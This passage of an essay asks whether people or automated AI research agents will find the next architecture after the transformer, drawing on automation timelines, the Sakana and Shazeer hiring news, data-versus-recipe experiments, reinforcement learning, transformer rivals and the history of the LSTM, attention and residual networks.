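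Sanderson suggests partly getting around this by rewarding an AI for explaining a lot with small, simple concepts, though he doesn't think it would be easy. Patel replies that people manage to judge ideas somehow, so AIs obviously will too at some point. He may well be right, but without a date his reply doesn't help predict whether AIs or humans will find the next architecture first.

A better reply is that architectures are much quicker to check than theories. The transformer's first translation scores were enough to make people try it on other tasks, whereas group theory went decades without a comparable result. The argument from slow verification is therefore strong only for a design that starts out worse than the transformer, as Copernicus's theory started out worse than Ptolemy's.

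Slow verification also doesn't obviously favour people. Human experts received Galois's papers and rejected them. Galois's idea survived because there were many mathematicians over many years, and one of them eventually took an interest. A laboratory could run thousands of agents with different tastes, though the agents would probably be more alike than Lagrange and Liouville were.

Slow recognition of great ideas does help the human side in one way. If such ideas can go unnoticed for years, the transformer's successor may already be in a paper that nobody cites. Patel thinks agents are especially good at connecting things in the existing literature, so an agent might find it. Under the rule set out earlier, this would count as a human advance because a person proposed the design. The agent would have a much better claim to the discovery if it had to combine three neglected papers into something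 new.

### Freedom to fail

Llion Jones, one of the eight researchers behind the transformer, is now chief technology officer of the Japanese company Sakana AI. He argued in a 2025 TED talk that the success of the current approach has stifled the kind of research freedom that produced it. In September 2026, the company's *Introducing Sakana AI's Frontier Intelligence Group* announced a group meant to restore some of that freedom. Sakana AI (2026) accepts that researchers can keep making progress by tweaking today's popular components. That progress gives them a strong incentive to keep tweaking, even though current models still make things up, use a lot of energy and do badly in unfamiliar situations.

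The company also expects a new approach to look worse at first. It points out that artificial neural networks have existed since the 1970s but began to beat the alternatives across many fields only in the mid-2010s, so somebody had to keep working on them against prevailing opinion. Members of the group therefore get time for speculative work without pressure to raise benchmark scores. The company encourages them to choose research that wouldn't happen without them, which also frees them from worrying that someone else will publish first. The announcement gives the example of liquid crystals, which a botanist discovered while studying carrots.

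Most of this seems right about how research works. It supports giving researchers freedom, but it doesn't show that only people can use that freedom. An agent has no career to protect, so a laboratory could give 500 agents a strange idea each and lose only compute if 499 failed. Very few people would volunteer to spend two years on an idea that would probably fail. In practice, companies mostly give agents a target and a score, and the agents learned from the same literature that led human researchers to favor transformers. The companies could choose differently. So far, automated searches have mostly chosen among options that people specified, which is the opposite of what Jones recommends.

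Sakana AI is working on both possibilities. In the same announcement, it calls self-improving AI "a natural option" for finding the next breakthrough, and it has a separate laboratory for that work. The new group's early projects include a network whose artificial neurons are closer to biological ones, a brain-inspired method for training networks of up to 1,000 layers, and a way to make transformers more efficient to run. So even researchers with permission to ignore the transformer spend some of their time improving it, and none of these projects has replaced it yet.

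### OpenAI hires one of the eight

OpenAI has made an expensive bet on human judgment by hiring Noam Shazeer, another of the transformer's designers, to lead its research on architecture (eWeek, *OpenAI Hires Google AI Veteran Noam Shazeer After $2.7B Character.AI Deal*). Shazeer left Google, where he co-led the Gemini models, in June 2026. When he announced the move on social media, Altman replied that Shazeer was one of the people he had "most wanted to work with" since OpenAI began (Moyo, 2026, *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer*).

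Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) concludes that companies racing to automate AI research still place "extraordinary value" on a few people who know how to direct it. These people have a sense of which ideas to pursue and experience running enormous experiments, and other good researchers want to work with them. OpenAI would have had less reason to hire one of them in June if it had been sure that its agents could do all this within months. The appointment also fits Altman's remark in February that there is another architecture to find.

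OpenAI's hiring of Shazeer is weaker evidence about who will find the next architecture. A company that thought its agents had a 90% chance of finding it might still hire him for the other 10%, since one salary is small next to the cost of a large training run. Hiring him would also take him away from a rival. Long Yue, in *谷歌天才研究员Shazeer跳槽OpenAI* (2026), passes on reports that Shazeer will also keep developing the existing architecture while he explores new ones.

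Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion to bring Shazeer back in 2024 (Reuters, in The Standard's *Google Gemini co lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO bound OpenAI*). That figure doesn't measure what one person's ideas about architecture are worth, because the deal also covered a team of researchers and, according to eWeek, a licence to technology from Character.AI, the company he had co-founded.

Shazeer could well spend much of his time directing AI agents. If he sets the problem and picks the winner from thousands of designs they produce, the advance will count as human under the rule used here. It would be very different from the discovery in 2017, when people also proposed and built the design.

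### What a long timeline would mean

Some people expect humans to keep the lead simply because they think full automation is a long way off. Ege Erdil's median date for it, for example, is 2040. By contrast, in the debate Patel hosted, Daniel Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI research would be fully automated in 2027.

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about the chance of a software-only singularity. In this scenario, the supply of chips and real-world data stays fixed, but better AI systems might use them more efficiently to build still better AI systems, and the loop could continue until ten years of progress fit into six months. Erdil thinks the evidence for such a loop is too thin to make it likely within three years. Kokotajlo thinks it is more likely than not, and expects problems such as how much data AI systems need to disappear once research speeds up.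 Patel was struck by how much they agreed on, and both think even Erdil's odds, at most about one in five, are high enough that the world needs a plan.

Erdil's timelines have also become shorter. An earlier Dwarkesh Podcast interview with him and Tamay Besiroglu begins under the heading "AGI will take another 3 decades", though AGI is not quite the same thing as full automation. In a conversation published by Epoch AI, he said that some of his November 2023 predictions, including those about mathematics, had been too conservative.

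Even if Erdil is right about 2040, a person may not design the next architecture. Full automation requires AI to do every part of the job, including whatever it is worst at. To be the main source of one architecture, AI systems only have to propose it and either choose the problem or recognize the design's value. They could do that in 2030 and still need people for many other tasks.

Suppose, for illustration, that each year until full automation arrives, people have a 5% chance of finding the next great architecture and partly automated systems have a 10% chance. If full automation takes two years, people have about a 9% chance of finding the architecture first in that time. If it takes fourteen years, their chance rises to about 29%. Their chance never exceeds about a third, however long the wait, because the systems are twice as likely to succeed in any given year. If the systems' yearly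 chance were 1% instead, people would be much more likely than the systems to find it first over a long wait.

A long timeline to general superintelligence gives human researchers more years to look for the next advance, but how good partly automated research is during those years matters more. Lambert, for example, doesn't expect general superintelligence any time soon, but he still thinks agents could be doing most of the architecture research on today's kind of model before 2030.

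## The case that no single new architecture will matter as much

The first two cases assume that there is another architecture advance as large as the transformer to find, which some people doubt. They think models now improve mainly through better data, new training methods and many small design changes, and that a successor to the transformer would be just one more improvement among these. The next advance of that size might not be an architecture, in which case it would hardly matter whether people or AI systems were better at finding architectures.

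*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) states part of this view in its title, and describes 2022 to 2024 as years when laboratories mostly made their models and data sets bigger. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, better data may explain most of what researchers called algorithmic progress, and a handful of changes whose gains grow with scale may explain much of the rest. The second explanation fits this view poorly, because people hope the next transformer will be a change of that kind.

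### Seven recipes and seven data sets

Patel and Han tested the claim about data in an experiment published in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one public recipe for building a model and one public collection of training text. A recipe covers the architecture and the training method, including the random starting weights and the rule for turning gradients into weight changes. The first recipe was GPT-2's and the last was that of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They then trained a model with each recipe on each data set, 49 combinations in all.

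The text changed a great deal over those years. The 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens, all from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 collection held pages from scrapes of the whole web that a trained filter had scored as most likely to improve a model.

Patel and Han compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, because they couldn't compare the loss of models that had learned from different text. They repeated the main comparisons at five compute budgets, up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and asked how much compute a newer version needed to match an older one's score. At the largest budget, the 2025 data gave a compute-efficiency gain of 12.0, so a model trained on it needed about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to match one trained on the 2019 data with 10¹⁹. Six years of changes to the model recipe gave a gain of 3.7.

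That is 1.51 times a year for data and 1.24 times a year for the recipes. Changing both together gave 1.57 times a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, far less than the 44-fold product of the two separate gains.

These were very small models. The largest compute budget was only about three times what Vaswani and colleagues used for their smaller transformer in 2017. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, but that limit is still ten million times the largest budget in these experiments. Patel and Han suspect that data quality matters less in large models. A small model has little capacity to waste on junk, while a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality.

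They also think the 3.7 understates the work on models, whose main value, in their view, was making larger amounts of compute usable. In big training runs, gradients blow up, memory runs out, and training can become hopelessly slow. Many of the refinements since 2019 address these problems, but a refinement that keeps a huge run from collapsing doesn't help a run too small to collapse. The experiment also didn't count changes that make a finished model cheaper to use.

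The choice of benchmarks mattered too. One of the middle data sets, the Pile, added medical papers, patents, legal opinions and computer code, and models trained on it scored lower than those trained on the plain web pages of 2019. This didn't surprise Patel and Han, since knowing patent law helps little on ten benchmarks in ordinary English. The Pile might well have done better on a coding benchmark.

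The larger difficulty for the third view is that GPT-2 and OLMo 2 are both transformers. The experiment covers six years in which nobody replaced the architecture, so it can't measure the gain from replacing it. If Patel and Han had started with an LSTM from 2016, their model gain would have included the switch to the transformer, which Gundlach and colleagues put at about 77-fold at 2017 levels of compute. That is larger than the gain from six years of better data, although the lower estimates of the transformer's gain are not. The experiment does support the claim that ordinary work on the transformer has been worth less than ordinary work on data, at least in small models.

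### Equal loss, 22 points apart

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, provides a better example for the third view. Pachocki had proposed that laboratories use pretraining loss to agree on limits for their models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied that this loss doesn't capture the effect of reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. He cited OpenAI's own models as evidence. GPT-4o and the reasoning models o1 and o3 all have losses between 0.902 and 0.904, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

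o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released eleven months earlier. Epoch AI found that the best score on its public index rose by 6 points a year among models that don't reason at length. At that rate, a gain of 22 points would take more than three and a half years. The two versions of the index differ only slightly, with o3 at 147 on the public one.

By contrast, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored only 137 despite a loss of about 0.876, an improvement on GPT-4o worth more than a year of progress at OpenAI's pace at the time. Kaplan concludes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show a milder mismatch between loss and score, scoring 130, 133 and 140 with nearly the same loss.

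Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning. OpenAI hasn't published its method, but a well-known one from the Chinese company DeepSeek, called GRPO, gives the general idea. The model makes several attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check. Each attempt gets a reward $r$, say 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the training program compares that with the rest of the group:

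$$A = \frac{r - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training then makes the attempts with a positive $A$ more likely and the others less likely. If two attempts out of eight are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. This training changes the model's weights but not its architecture.

If all eight attempts fail, though, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from them. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries fails all eight about 99% of the time, while one that solves it once in four tries does so only about 10% of the time. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* argues that reinforcement learning began to work on language models partly because pretraining had made them good enough to earn some reward. So the gain from GPT-4o to o3 needed no new architecture,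 but it did need a strong pretrained model, and a better architecture could produce a stronger one.

The comparison has two limitations. OpenAI hasn't disclosed either model's architecture, so equal loss is only indirect evidence that the architecture stayed the same. And o3 reasons at length before it answers, so part of the improvement requires extra computation for every question.

Reasoning models also count against the view that progress now comes only in small pieces. They were a large advance, because they work across many tasks, every leading laboratory has adopted them, and they opened up a new way to use compute. By the three tests set out earlier, they come close to being as large an advance as the transformer, though they aren't a new architecture. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, the writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's scores began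 to climb about twice as fast in 2024 and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, and suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning was the cause both times.

Still, that one idea depends on a lot of small work. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has built thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning. A person or an agent had to make each one. If the next 20 points will come from this kind of work, a laboratory might reasonably assign its researchers to it and leave the architecture for later.

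### Rivals to the transformer

Many people are still trying to replace the transformer, or at least its attention mechanism. Most of their designs aim to reduce the computation attention requires, which grows with the square of the sequence length.

State-space models go back to carrying a fixed-size memory from token to token, as the LSTM did, but with an update simple enough to train in parallel:

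$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the new token's vector and $h$ is the memory. In Mamba, the best-known design of this kind, the network works out $A_t$ and $B_t$ from the new token without waiting for the previous memory. That lets a GPU merge two steps into one before it knows what the memory holds, because

$$h_2 = A_2A_1h_0 + A_2B_1x_1 + B_2x_2$$

It can then merge pairs of pairs, and so on, and get through 1,000 steps in about ten rounds. The amount of arithmetic grows only in proportion to the length of the text. But these models still have trouble copying an exact detail from far back, because a fixed-size memory can't hold everything.

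Hybrids deal with this by keeping some attention layers for exact recall and using layers that need less compute everywhere else. Sparse attention keeps attention in every layer but has each token look at only some of the earlier ones. *The Post-Transformer Era* explains that DeepSeek's V3.2 learns which tokens to ignore. A small scoring network picks up to 2,048 earlier tokens for each new one, or about 2% of a 100,000-token text. That network still has to score every earlier token, so compute still grows quadratically with the length of the text, but much less of it is needed.

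Diffusion language models start with blanks or noise and fill in the text over several passes, many tokens at a time, which can be much faster than generating one token after another. The network that fills in the text is usually a transformer, so diffusion mostly competes with the usual way of generating text rather than the transformer itself.

| Rival | Examples | What is left of the transformer |
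|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | DeepSeek V3.2 | nearly everything |
| Diffusion | Inception's Mercury, Google's Gemini Diffusion | usually the whole network, without the mask on later tokens |
| Hybrid | AI21 Labs' Jamba, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, Nvidia's Nemotron-H, IBM's Granite 4.0 | some attention layers (one in eight in Jamba) |
| State-space model | Mamba, Cartesia's speech models | no attention |
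| New design | Pathway's BDH | least, by intention |

Pathway has the most ambitious aims of these companies. Its chief executive, Zuzanna Stamirowska, told Lorica (2026) in *What Comes After Transformers?* that transformers are badly suited to handling time and learning from experience, and that making them reason in words is a patch. The company wants models that reason internally and keep learning as they work. The BDH model they discussed has 150 million weights, about a tenth as many as the largest GPT-2 from 2019. *The Post-Transformer Era* describes another design, which has a separate long-term memory. It had been shown to work only at about 1.3 billion weights, and its builders had not yet worked out what the memory should keep.

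The largest publicly known rivals to the transformer are mostly those that keep the most of its design, as we would expect if the third view is right. TheSequence's *Transformers or Not?* (2026) attributes the transformer's dominance to its having the best "scaling story", meaning that it improves surprisingly smoothly with more data and compute. A rival's developers have to show that it scales the same way, which costs a great deal of money.

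However, even *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* notes that by mid-2025 large companies were adopting bigger architectural changes than before, citing DeepSeek's compressed form of attention and Google's Gemma 3n.

### The Frankle–Rush wager

Jonathan Frankle, then at the startup MosaicML, publicly bet Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech and Hugging Face that a "Transformer-like model" will still hold the state of the art on most benchmarked tasks in natural language processing on 1 January 2027. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?* reproduces the proposition. They had made the bet by October 2022, when it appeared in the notes to an interview with Rush, Potts (2022), in *Podcast episode*.

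Frankle looks very likely to win. In November 2025, nineteen forecasters on Metaculus gave a similar proposition a 98% chance. Traders on Manifold, who use play money, were at only 64% in April 2026, but less than four weeks now remain, and no developer of a leading model is known to have dropped the transformer.

The term "transformer-like" in Frankle and Rush's bet is ambiguous. One Manifold trader who asked Rush about mixture-of-experts models reported that they count as transformers if the experts are transformers. Another trader asked about hybrids such as Jamba and got no clear answer. If a leading closed model turned out to be seven-eighths state-space layers, Frankle and Rush could disagree about whether it counts.

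A third trader had bet against the transformer and then sold, expecting researchers to mostly give up looking for architectures and work on reinforcement learning instead. That reasoning is an example of the third view. If the trader was right, Frankle would win partly because so few people were still looking for a replacement, and his win would not be evidence about 2028.

### Nine quiet years

One objection to the third view is that large advances are rare, so long waits between them are normal. Twenty years passed between the LSTM and the transformer. If advances of this size have a 5% chance of arriving in any given year, or about one every twenty years, the chance of seeing none in the nine years since 2017 is 0.95⁹, or 63%. Someone who initially thought this rate and "never another" equally likely should now put the chance of "never" at about 61%. Nine years without an advance is therefore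 only weak evidence for the third view, and the 5% rate is itself uncertain because it is based on a single gap.

More people are looking for a new architecture now than before 2017, and with far more compute, so the lack of a comparable advance since then is stronger evidence against another one. If the chance of finding one were 20% a year, the probability of nine years without one would be only 13%. But many of those people have been improving the transformer, and that work can go on for a long time without producing a replacement.

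There are still reasons to want a replacement for the transformer. Dubach argues that its worst properties are mathematical limits that no amount of data or engineering will remove, and cites a proof that the computation attention requires grows quadratically with input length. The proof applies only to attention computed in full and rests on a standard conjecture about how hard certain problems are. Sparse attention avoids this limit by computing less, but it may miss something. Patel and Han point out that filtering a fixed stock of web pages can help only so much, and they didn't test whether artificial text can provide further gains. If gains from data slow down, laboratories will have more reason to risk trying a new design.

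OpenAI's record of its own pretraining loss shows slow progress from 2022 to 2025, then a speed-up that Cotra and Denain date to February 2026. Anyone who extended the earlier trend would have missed the speed-up, but it isn't clear that a large idea was behind it. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, fixed the problem, and then applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model of around March 2026 in much the same terms. gw doesn't claim to know that this explanation is right, only that any alternative should have to be more convincing. If it is right, the jump supports the third view, because many modest improvements together would have looked like a breakthrough from outside.

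The transformer could be replaced the same way, one layer at a time. Jamba has already replaced seven of every eight attention layers. If other companies reduce attention to one layer in twenty and then to none, with a different team or AI agent responsible for each step, the leading models of 2032 might contain no attention and have no founding paper. The change from 2017 would be as large as the one from the LSTM to the transformer, but there would be no single discovery to credit to people or AI systems.

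## How past architecture shifts came about

Patel thinks the transformer recombined known parts, while Clark thinks it was a rare leap. The transformer's history helps settle this, as do those of five other changes: the LSTM, attention for translation, residual networks, mixture-of-experts models and state-space models. Few of these were as large as the transformer, but for each we can ask what limit it removed, what already existed, how its inventors arrived at it, and how long everyone else took to recognize its value.

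### An equation and an odd measurement

The LSTM came from theory. In 1991 Sepp Hochreiter, then a student in Munich, worked out why recurrent networks forget. In the simplest case, a single unit connected to itself, each step backwards multiplies the gradient by the unit's weight $w$ and by the slope $f'$ of its activation function. If that product is 0.9, a gradient sent back 100 steps shrinks to about 0.003% of its size. If it is 1.1, the gradient grows almost 14,000-fold. The gradient keeps its size only if

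$$w \cdot f' = 1$$

at every step, which calls for an additive memory, the cell state. Hochreiter and his supervisor, Jürgen Schmidhuber, published the LSTM in 1997. The equation came close to dictating the design. It didn't dictate all of it, since the first version had no forget gate, and Schmidhuber's group added one a few years later after finding that the memory could grow without limit. LSTMs became the usual design for speech and translation only in the 2010s, once researchers had GPUs and large data sets.

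Residual networks came out of an unexpected result in 2015, when Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft found that an image-recognition network with 56 layers did worse than one with 20, even on its own training images. The deeper network should have done at least as well, because its 36 extra layers could have copied their input unchanged, but training evidently couldn't find that solution. So the researchers made copying the default by adding each block's input to its output, and won that year's main image-recognition contest with networks of up to 152 layers. Earlier in 2015, Schmidhuber's group had published highway networks, which did something similar with LSTM-style gates. Other researchers adopted the simpler residual version within months.

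People still explain the success of residual connections in different ways. The 2026 slides for CS224N, Stanford's course on language processing, group them with the LSTM and attention as remedies for vanishing gradients. But Kaiming He and colleagues thought vanishing gradients were probably not the problem, because their networks already rescaled the signals between layers. They removed a limit on network depth without being sure what caused it.

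### Bahdanau's cursors

Early neural translation systems used one recurrent network to encode a sentence as a single vector of fixed size and another to generate the translation from that vector. Yoshua Bengio, whose Montreal laboratory introduced attention for translation in 2014, told Turing Post that applying this method to a book would be like reading the whole book in French and then writing the English from memory.

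Dzmitry Bahdanau, an intern there, first planned to have two cursors move through the source and the translation, but this was too complicated to build before the internship ended. He then tried moving both cursors in step, which worked, but he found it inelegant. Remembering his school translation exercises, where your eyes go back and forth between the two texts, helped. He let the network learn where to look by scoring the source words and taking a weighted average. By his account, this worked on the first try. His collaborator Kyunghyun Cho recalls, in SuperDataScience's *Attention, World Models and the Future of AI*, that Bahdanau described the idea on paper one morning and that he immediately sensed it would work.

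The translation scores reproduced in Notes by Lex's *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* were mixed. Adding attention raised a recurrent translator from 17.8 to 26.8 BLEU, and longer training took it to 28.5. Moses, an older statistical system that translated phrase by phrase, scored 33.3. The new network was slightly ahead only on sentences without unknown words. A search that kept only designs that beat the best existing system might have discarded attention, while one that compared the same network with and without attention would have found the nine-point gain.

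Bahdanau now thinks attention was inevitable once GPUs were good enough, but he admits he didn't foresee it as the core operation of a network. When he saw the transformer paper three years later, he told his labmates that recurrent networks were dead.

### How eight people replaced recurrence

Jakob Uszkoreit, who proposed the replacement, dates the problem to about 2015. In an interview with the venture capital firm a16z, he said that Google's first neural translation system was never, to his knowledge, trained on all the text the company had collected, because recurrent networks were too slow. His team was working on search, where there was at least a thousand times more text. On that data, crude networks that averaged the words in a sentence beat LSTMs. They often trained 10 or 20 times faster, so they could learn from much more text.

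These networks ignored nearly all word order, so they had trouble distinguishing a request for all nearby restaurants except Italian ones from a request for Italian restaurants that aren't nearby. The team wanted to keep the networks' speed while recovering the structure of the sentence.

Most of what the transformer's inventors needed already existed. Other researchers had used self-attention, which relates the positions in a text to each other, for reading comprehension and summarising, usually alongside a recurrent network. A rare exception was the decomposable attention model, which Uszkoreit, one of the transformer's inventors, co-developed in 2016. It compared two sentences using attention without recurrence. Rival teams were also trying to get rid of recurrence. Two of their designs, ByteNet and ConvS2S, used convolutions, which combine neighbouring words, but the number of operations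 needed to connect two words still grew with the distance between them.

According to Vaswani and colleagues' footnote, Uszkoreit suggested self-attention and started the effort to test it, and Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin designed and built the first models. Noam Shazeer contributed the scaling of the attention scores, the use of multiple attention heads and the fixed pattern that marks word positions. Niki Parmar built and tuned "countless model variants". Llion Jones tried other variants, wrote the first codebase and worked on fast inference. Łukasz Kaiser and Aidan Gomez replaced that codebase with Tensor2Tensor, which greatly improved the results.

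Shazeer joined the transformer project after hearing colleagues in a hallway talk about replacing LSTMs with attention. According to The Batch's *AI Transformed*, his response was "Heck yeah!" LSTMs had frustrated him because chips do arithmetic quickly but move data slowly. A chip that multiplies one vector by a table of weights spends 99% of its time fetching the table. A transformer spreads that fetching time over a whole sequence by applying the same weights to all of it at once.

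The team arrived at some of the design by removing parts of the model. Jones said at a 2024 event hosted by NVIDIA that they had started deleting parts to see how much worse it would get, and "to our surprise it started ...". Their published tests show which of the remaining parts mattered. The standard six-layer model scored 25.8 BLEU on a development set. The score fell to 23.7 with two layers and to 25.4 with 32 heads instead of eight. Replacing Shazeer's position pattern with one learned in training gave 25.7, so that choice hardly mattered. Smaller keys hurt quality, which led the team to suspect that something more sophisticated than multiplying queries by keys might work better.

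The larger transformer scored 28.4 on English-to-German translation, two points above the best earlier system. On English to French, it scored 41.8 (one passage of the paper gives 41.0) after training for three and a half days on eight GPUs. This took about a fiftieth of the compute used to train the best earlier combination of networks. The best earlier single network on both language pairs was a mixture-of-experts model that Shazeer and others had published a few months before.

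On French translation, the smaller transformer scored 38.1, below all four earlier single networks in the comparison, though it had used at most a thirtieth of the compute of any of them. Someone who looked only at these scores and ignored compute would have ranked the transformer last, although it became the most important architecture of the decade.

Jones remembers the work as organic and bottom-up, with ideas coming out of lunches and whiteboards and no pressure from management. VentureBeat's *Sakana AI's CTO says he's absolutely sick of transformers* quotes him as saying that the group "didn't actually have a good idea", but in the subtitles of the talk on 4English, he says that they did have a good idea and then had the freedom to work on it. Uszkoreit also rejects the idea of one big creative spark. He says many contributions were necessary and probably nobody was a leading expert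 in all of them.

On this evidence, Patel is closer to the truth than Clark. The transformer's parts were mostly old, and the team found the best arrangement through extensive testing. The only step that could count as a leap was the decision to drop recurrence entirely, and even that came from people who had already seen simpler networks perform better.

### What they didn't foresee

The authors expected the design to be useful beyond translation. Gomez says they aimed from the start to handle every kind of data, and the general name reflects that aim. By August, the team had begun to apply the design to images and video, according to *Transformer* (Uszkoreit, 2017).

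"Attention Is All You Need," the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, did not mention training one enormous model on general text and then using it for almost everything. Noam Shazeer, a co-author, later called this transfer between tasks a very pleasant surprise, and said it took off with BERT, a model Google released in 2018. One of the paper's stated goals, making text generation less sequential, has had much less success in the leading language models.

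Outsiders were slower to recognise the transformer's importance. Air Street Press' *Who remembers capsule networks?* describes the first discussion of the paper on Hacker News, a forum for programmers. Most commenters were interested or admiring, but some expected the work to be out of date within months, and one asked what it could do for capsule networks, a then fashionable design for image recognition. Recognising that transformers could support a major product took even longer. Huxiu's *Transformer奠基人Noam Shazeer离开Google加入OpenAI，担任架构研究负责人* (2026) reports that Shazeer had predicted that chatbots might replace search, but left Google in 2021 because it wouldn't release a chatbot called Meena over safety concerns.

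### Could it have come in 2015?

Patel reports that Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher with a long-unfinished essay on the subject, argues that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. Patel adds that many researchers before 2017 had already identified attention as a way to train in parallel and carry information across long texts.

Hardware was not the obstacle. Vaswani and colleagues trained on P100 chips, which came out in 2016, but they also estimated the speed of older ones. The K40, from 2013, managed about 3.7 trillion operations a second. Eight of them would have needed

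$$\frac{3.3 \times 10^{18}}{8 \times 3.7 \times 10^{12}} \approx 111{,}000 \text{ seconds}$$

or about 31 hours, for the smaller model, and nine days for the larger one. Older chips had less memory, so the real figures would be somewhat worse. But Bahdanau remembers Google running an LSTM on eight GPUs in 2014, so the machines existed. The search would have cost more than the final run. A hundred variants at 31 hours each would have taken one such machine over four months, or ten machines about two weeks, which Google could easily have afforded.

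The parts are a bigger problem for Douglas's date. Two years before the paper means June 2015.

| Part of the transformer | First public |
|---|---|
| Attention for translation | September 2014 |
| Adam, the rule it used for updating weights | December 2014 |
| Splitting rare words into pieces for translation | August 2015 |
| Residual connections | December 2015 |
| Attention without recurrence, for comparing sentences | June 2016 |
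| Layer normalisation, which rescales signals | July 2016 |

Anyone building a transformer in June 2015 would also have had to invent several of these parts. Some had substitutes, such as highway networks, which had appeared a month earlier, and an older way of rescaling signals, which suited text badly. A cruder transformer might have worked with those. Every important part was public by July 2016, eleven months before the paper, so "one year earlier" is well supported. "Two years earlier" is possible but takes more invention than Patel's account suggests.

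Uszkoreit's recollection supports Douglas's argument, though. If his group knew what was wrong with LSTMs in 2015, it took them two years to publish the transformer paper, and a team of AI agents working without breaks might have taken much less time.

These shifts look easier in hindsight than they were. *You Could've Invented Transformers* proposes a tutorial that would lay out a logical path to the transformer from n-gram models, which predict a word from the few words before it. Such a path probably exists, but a tutorial can leave out the failed attempts, and a researcher in 2015 could as reasonably have bet on convolutions or on networks with a separate memory. An AI agent wouldn't have to choose so carefully if it had enough compute to try them all.

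### Schmidhuber's network of 1991

Schmidhuber says he had the essential idea much earlier. In 1991 he described a pair of networks in which one learns to set the weights of the other while it reads. In modern terms, the first network produces a key $k$ and a value $v$ at each step, and adds their product to a table of "fast weights":

$$W_t = W_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{\top}$$

The second network then looks something up by multiplying the table by a query $q$. Since the table is just a sum of everything written so far, the result is

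$$W_t q_t = \sum_{i \le t} v_i \, (k_i \cdot q_t)$$

Each earlier value gets a weight based on how well its key matches the query, which is attention without the softmax. A 2021 paper that Schmidhuber co-wrote formally set out the equivalence for this "linear" attention.

The dispute is about how much credit the 1991 network deserves. Because it has no softmax, it can add everything into one table and discard the individual tokens, but a table with 64-number keys can store at most 64 associations without interference. The transformer uses softmax, so it has to keep every key and value, which takes more memory and computation but makes it good at exact recall. The 1991 network is therefore a forerunner of linear attention and is less closely related to the transformer.

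Schmidhuber also claims to have used the term "attention" first. Turing Post rejects this and adds that he never made the method work. Bahdanau says the Montreal group reached the idea independently, and nobody has produced evidence that Schmidhuber's earlier work influenced theirs. Schmidhuber deserves credit for the mechanism he described, but not, I think, for the transformer.

A mechanism closely related to attention was published in 1991, but almost nobody built on it for the next 26 years. In 1991, nobody had the chips or the training text to show how well it could work.

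### Ideas that waited for hardware

Mixture-of-experts models waited about as long. Robert Jacobs, Geoffrey Hinton and others proposed them in 1991, as a way to let several small networks specialise in different parts of a problem. The version that matters now removes a different limit. In an ordinary network every weight takes part in processing every token, so a model that stores more also costs more to run. A mixture-of-experts layer has a small router that scores all the experts $E_i$ for each token and runs only the best few:

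$$y = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top } k} g_i(x)\, E_i(x)$$

Here $g_i$ is the weight the router gives to expert $i$. With 64 experts and $k = 2$, the layer stores the weights of all 64 experts but runs only two for each input. Shazeer and colleagues made this work at large scale in 2017, placing the layer between LSTM layers. They needed to add a penalty during training because the router otherwise tends to send every input to the same few experts. Most developers adopted the idea only in the 2020s, when their models had grown large enough for the savings in computation to outweigh the added complexity.

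State-space models, like the LSTM, started from theory. Engineers had used the basic equations since the 1960s to track things like spacecraft. In 2020, Albert Gu and colleagues asked how a fixed-size memory could best summarise all its past input, and derived a particular table of weights for updating it. On a test that feeds in images of digits one pixel at a time, replacing random weights with the derived ones raised accuracy from 60% to 98%. The theory gave researchers a good starting point, but later experiments showed that little of it was necessary, because much simpler tables did nearly as well. Mamba, in 2023, used one of these simpler tables. Companies began using state-space layers in hybrid models within a year or so.

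Several of these ideas are examples of what the computer scientist Sara Hooker called the hardware lottery, in a 2020 essay of that name. She argued that a research idea can win because it suits the chips and software of its time, even if it isn't the best idea available. Neural networks struggled for decades until researchers discovered that chips made for video games could train them. Hooker also cites capsule networks as an idea that fits current hardware badly.

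The transformer won this lottery, though not by luck alone. Shazeer told The Batch that he had wasted much of his first few years in deep learning on things that could never have worked because they were computationally inefficient. By 2017 he was choosing ideas for their fit with the hardware. Hooker's main point still holds, since Shazeer would have been unlikely to pursue a design that needed a different kind of chip.

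### Diagnosis and divine benevolence

Most of these cases fit the view that architecture research exists to remove obstacles to scaling, such as vanishing gradients, idle chips or a memory that is too small. On this view, making a network bigger improves it predictably only after researchers have removed all such obstacles, and each removal lets models grow until they reach the next one. The architect's job is to predict the next obstacle and postpone it, often with small reductions in loss as a side effect.

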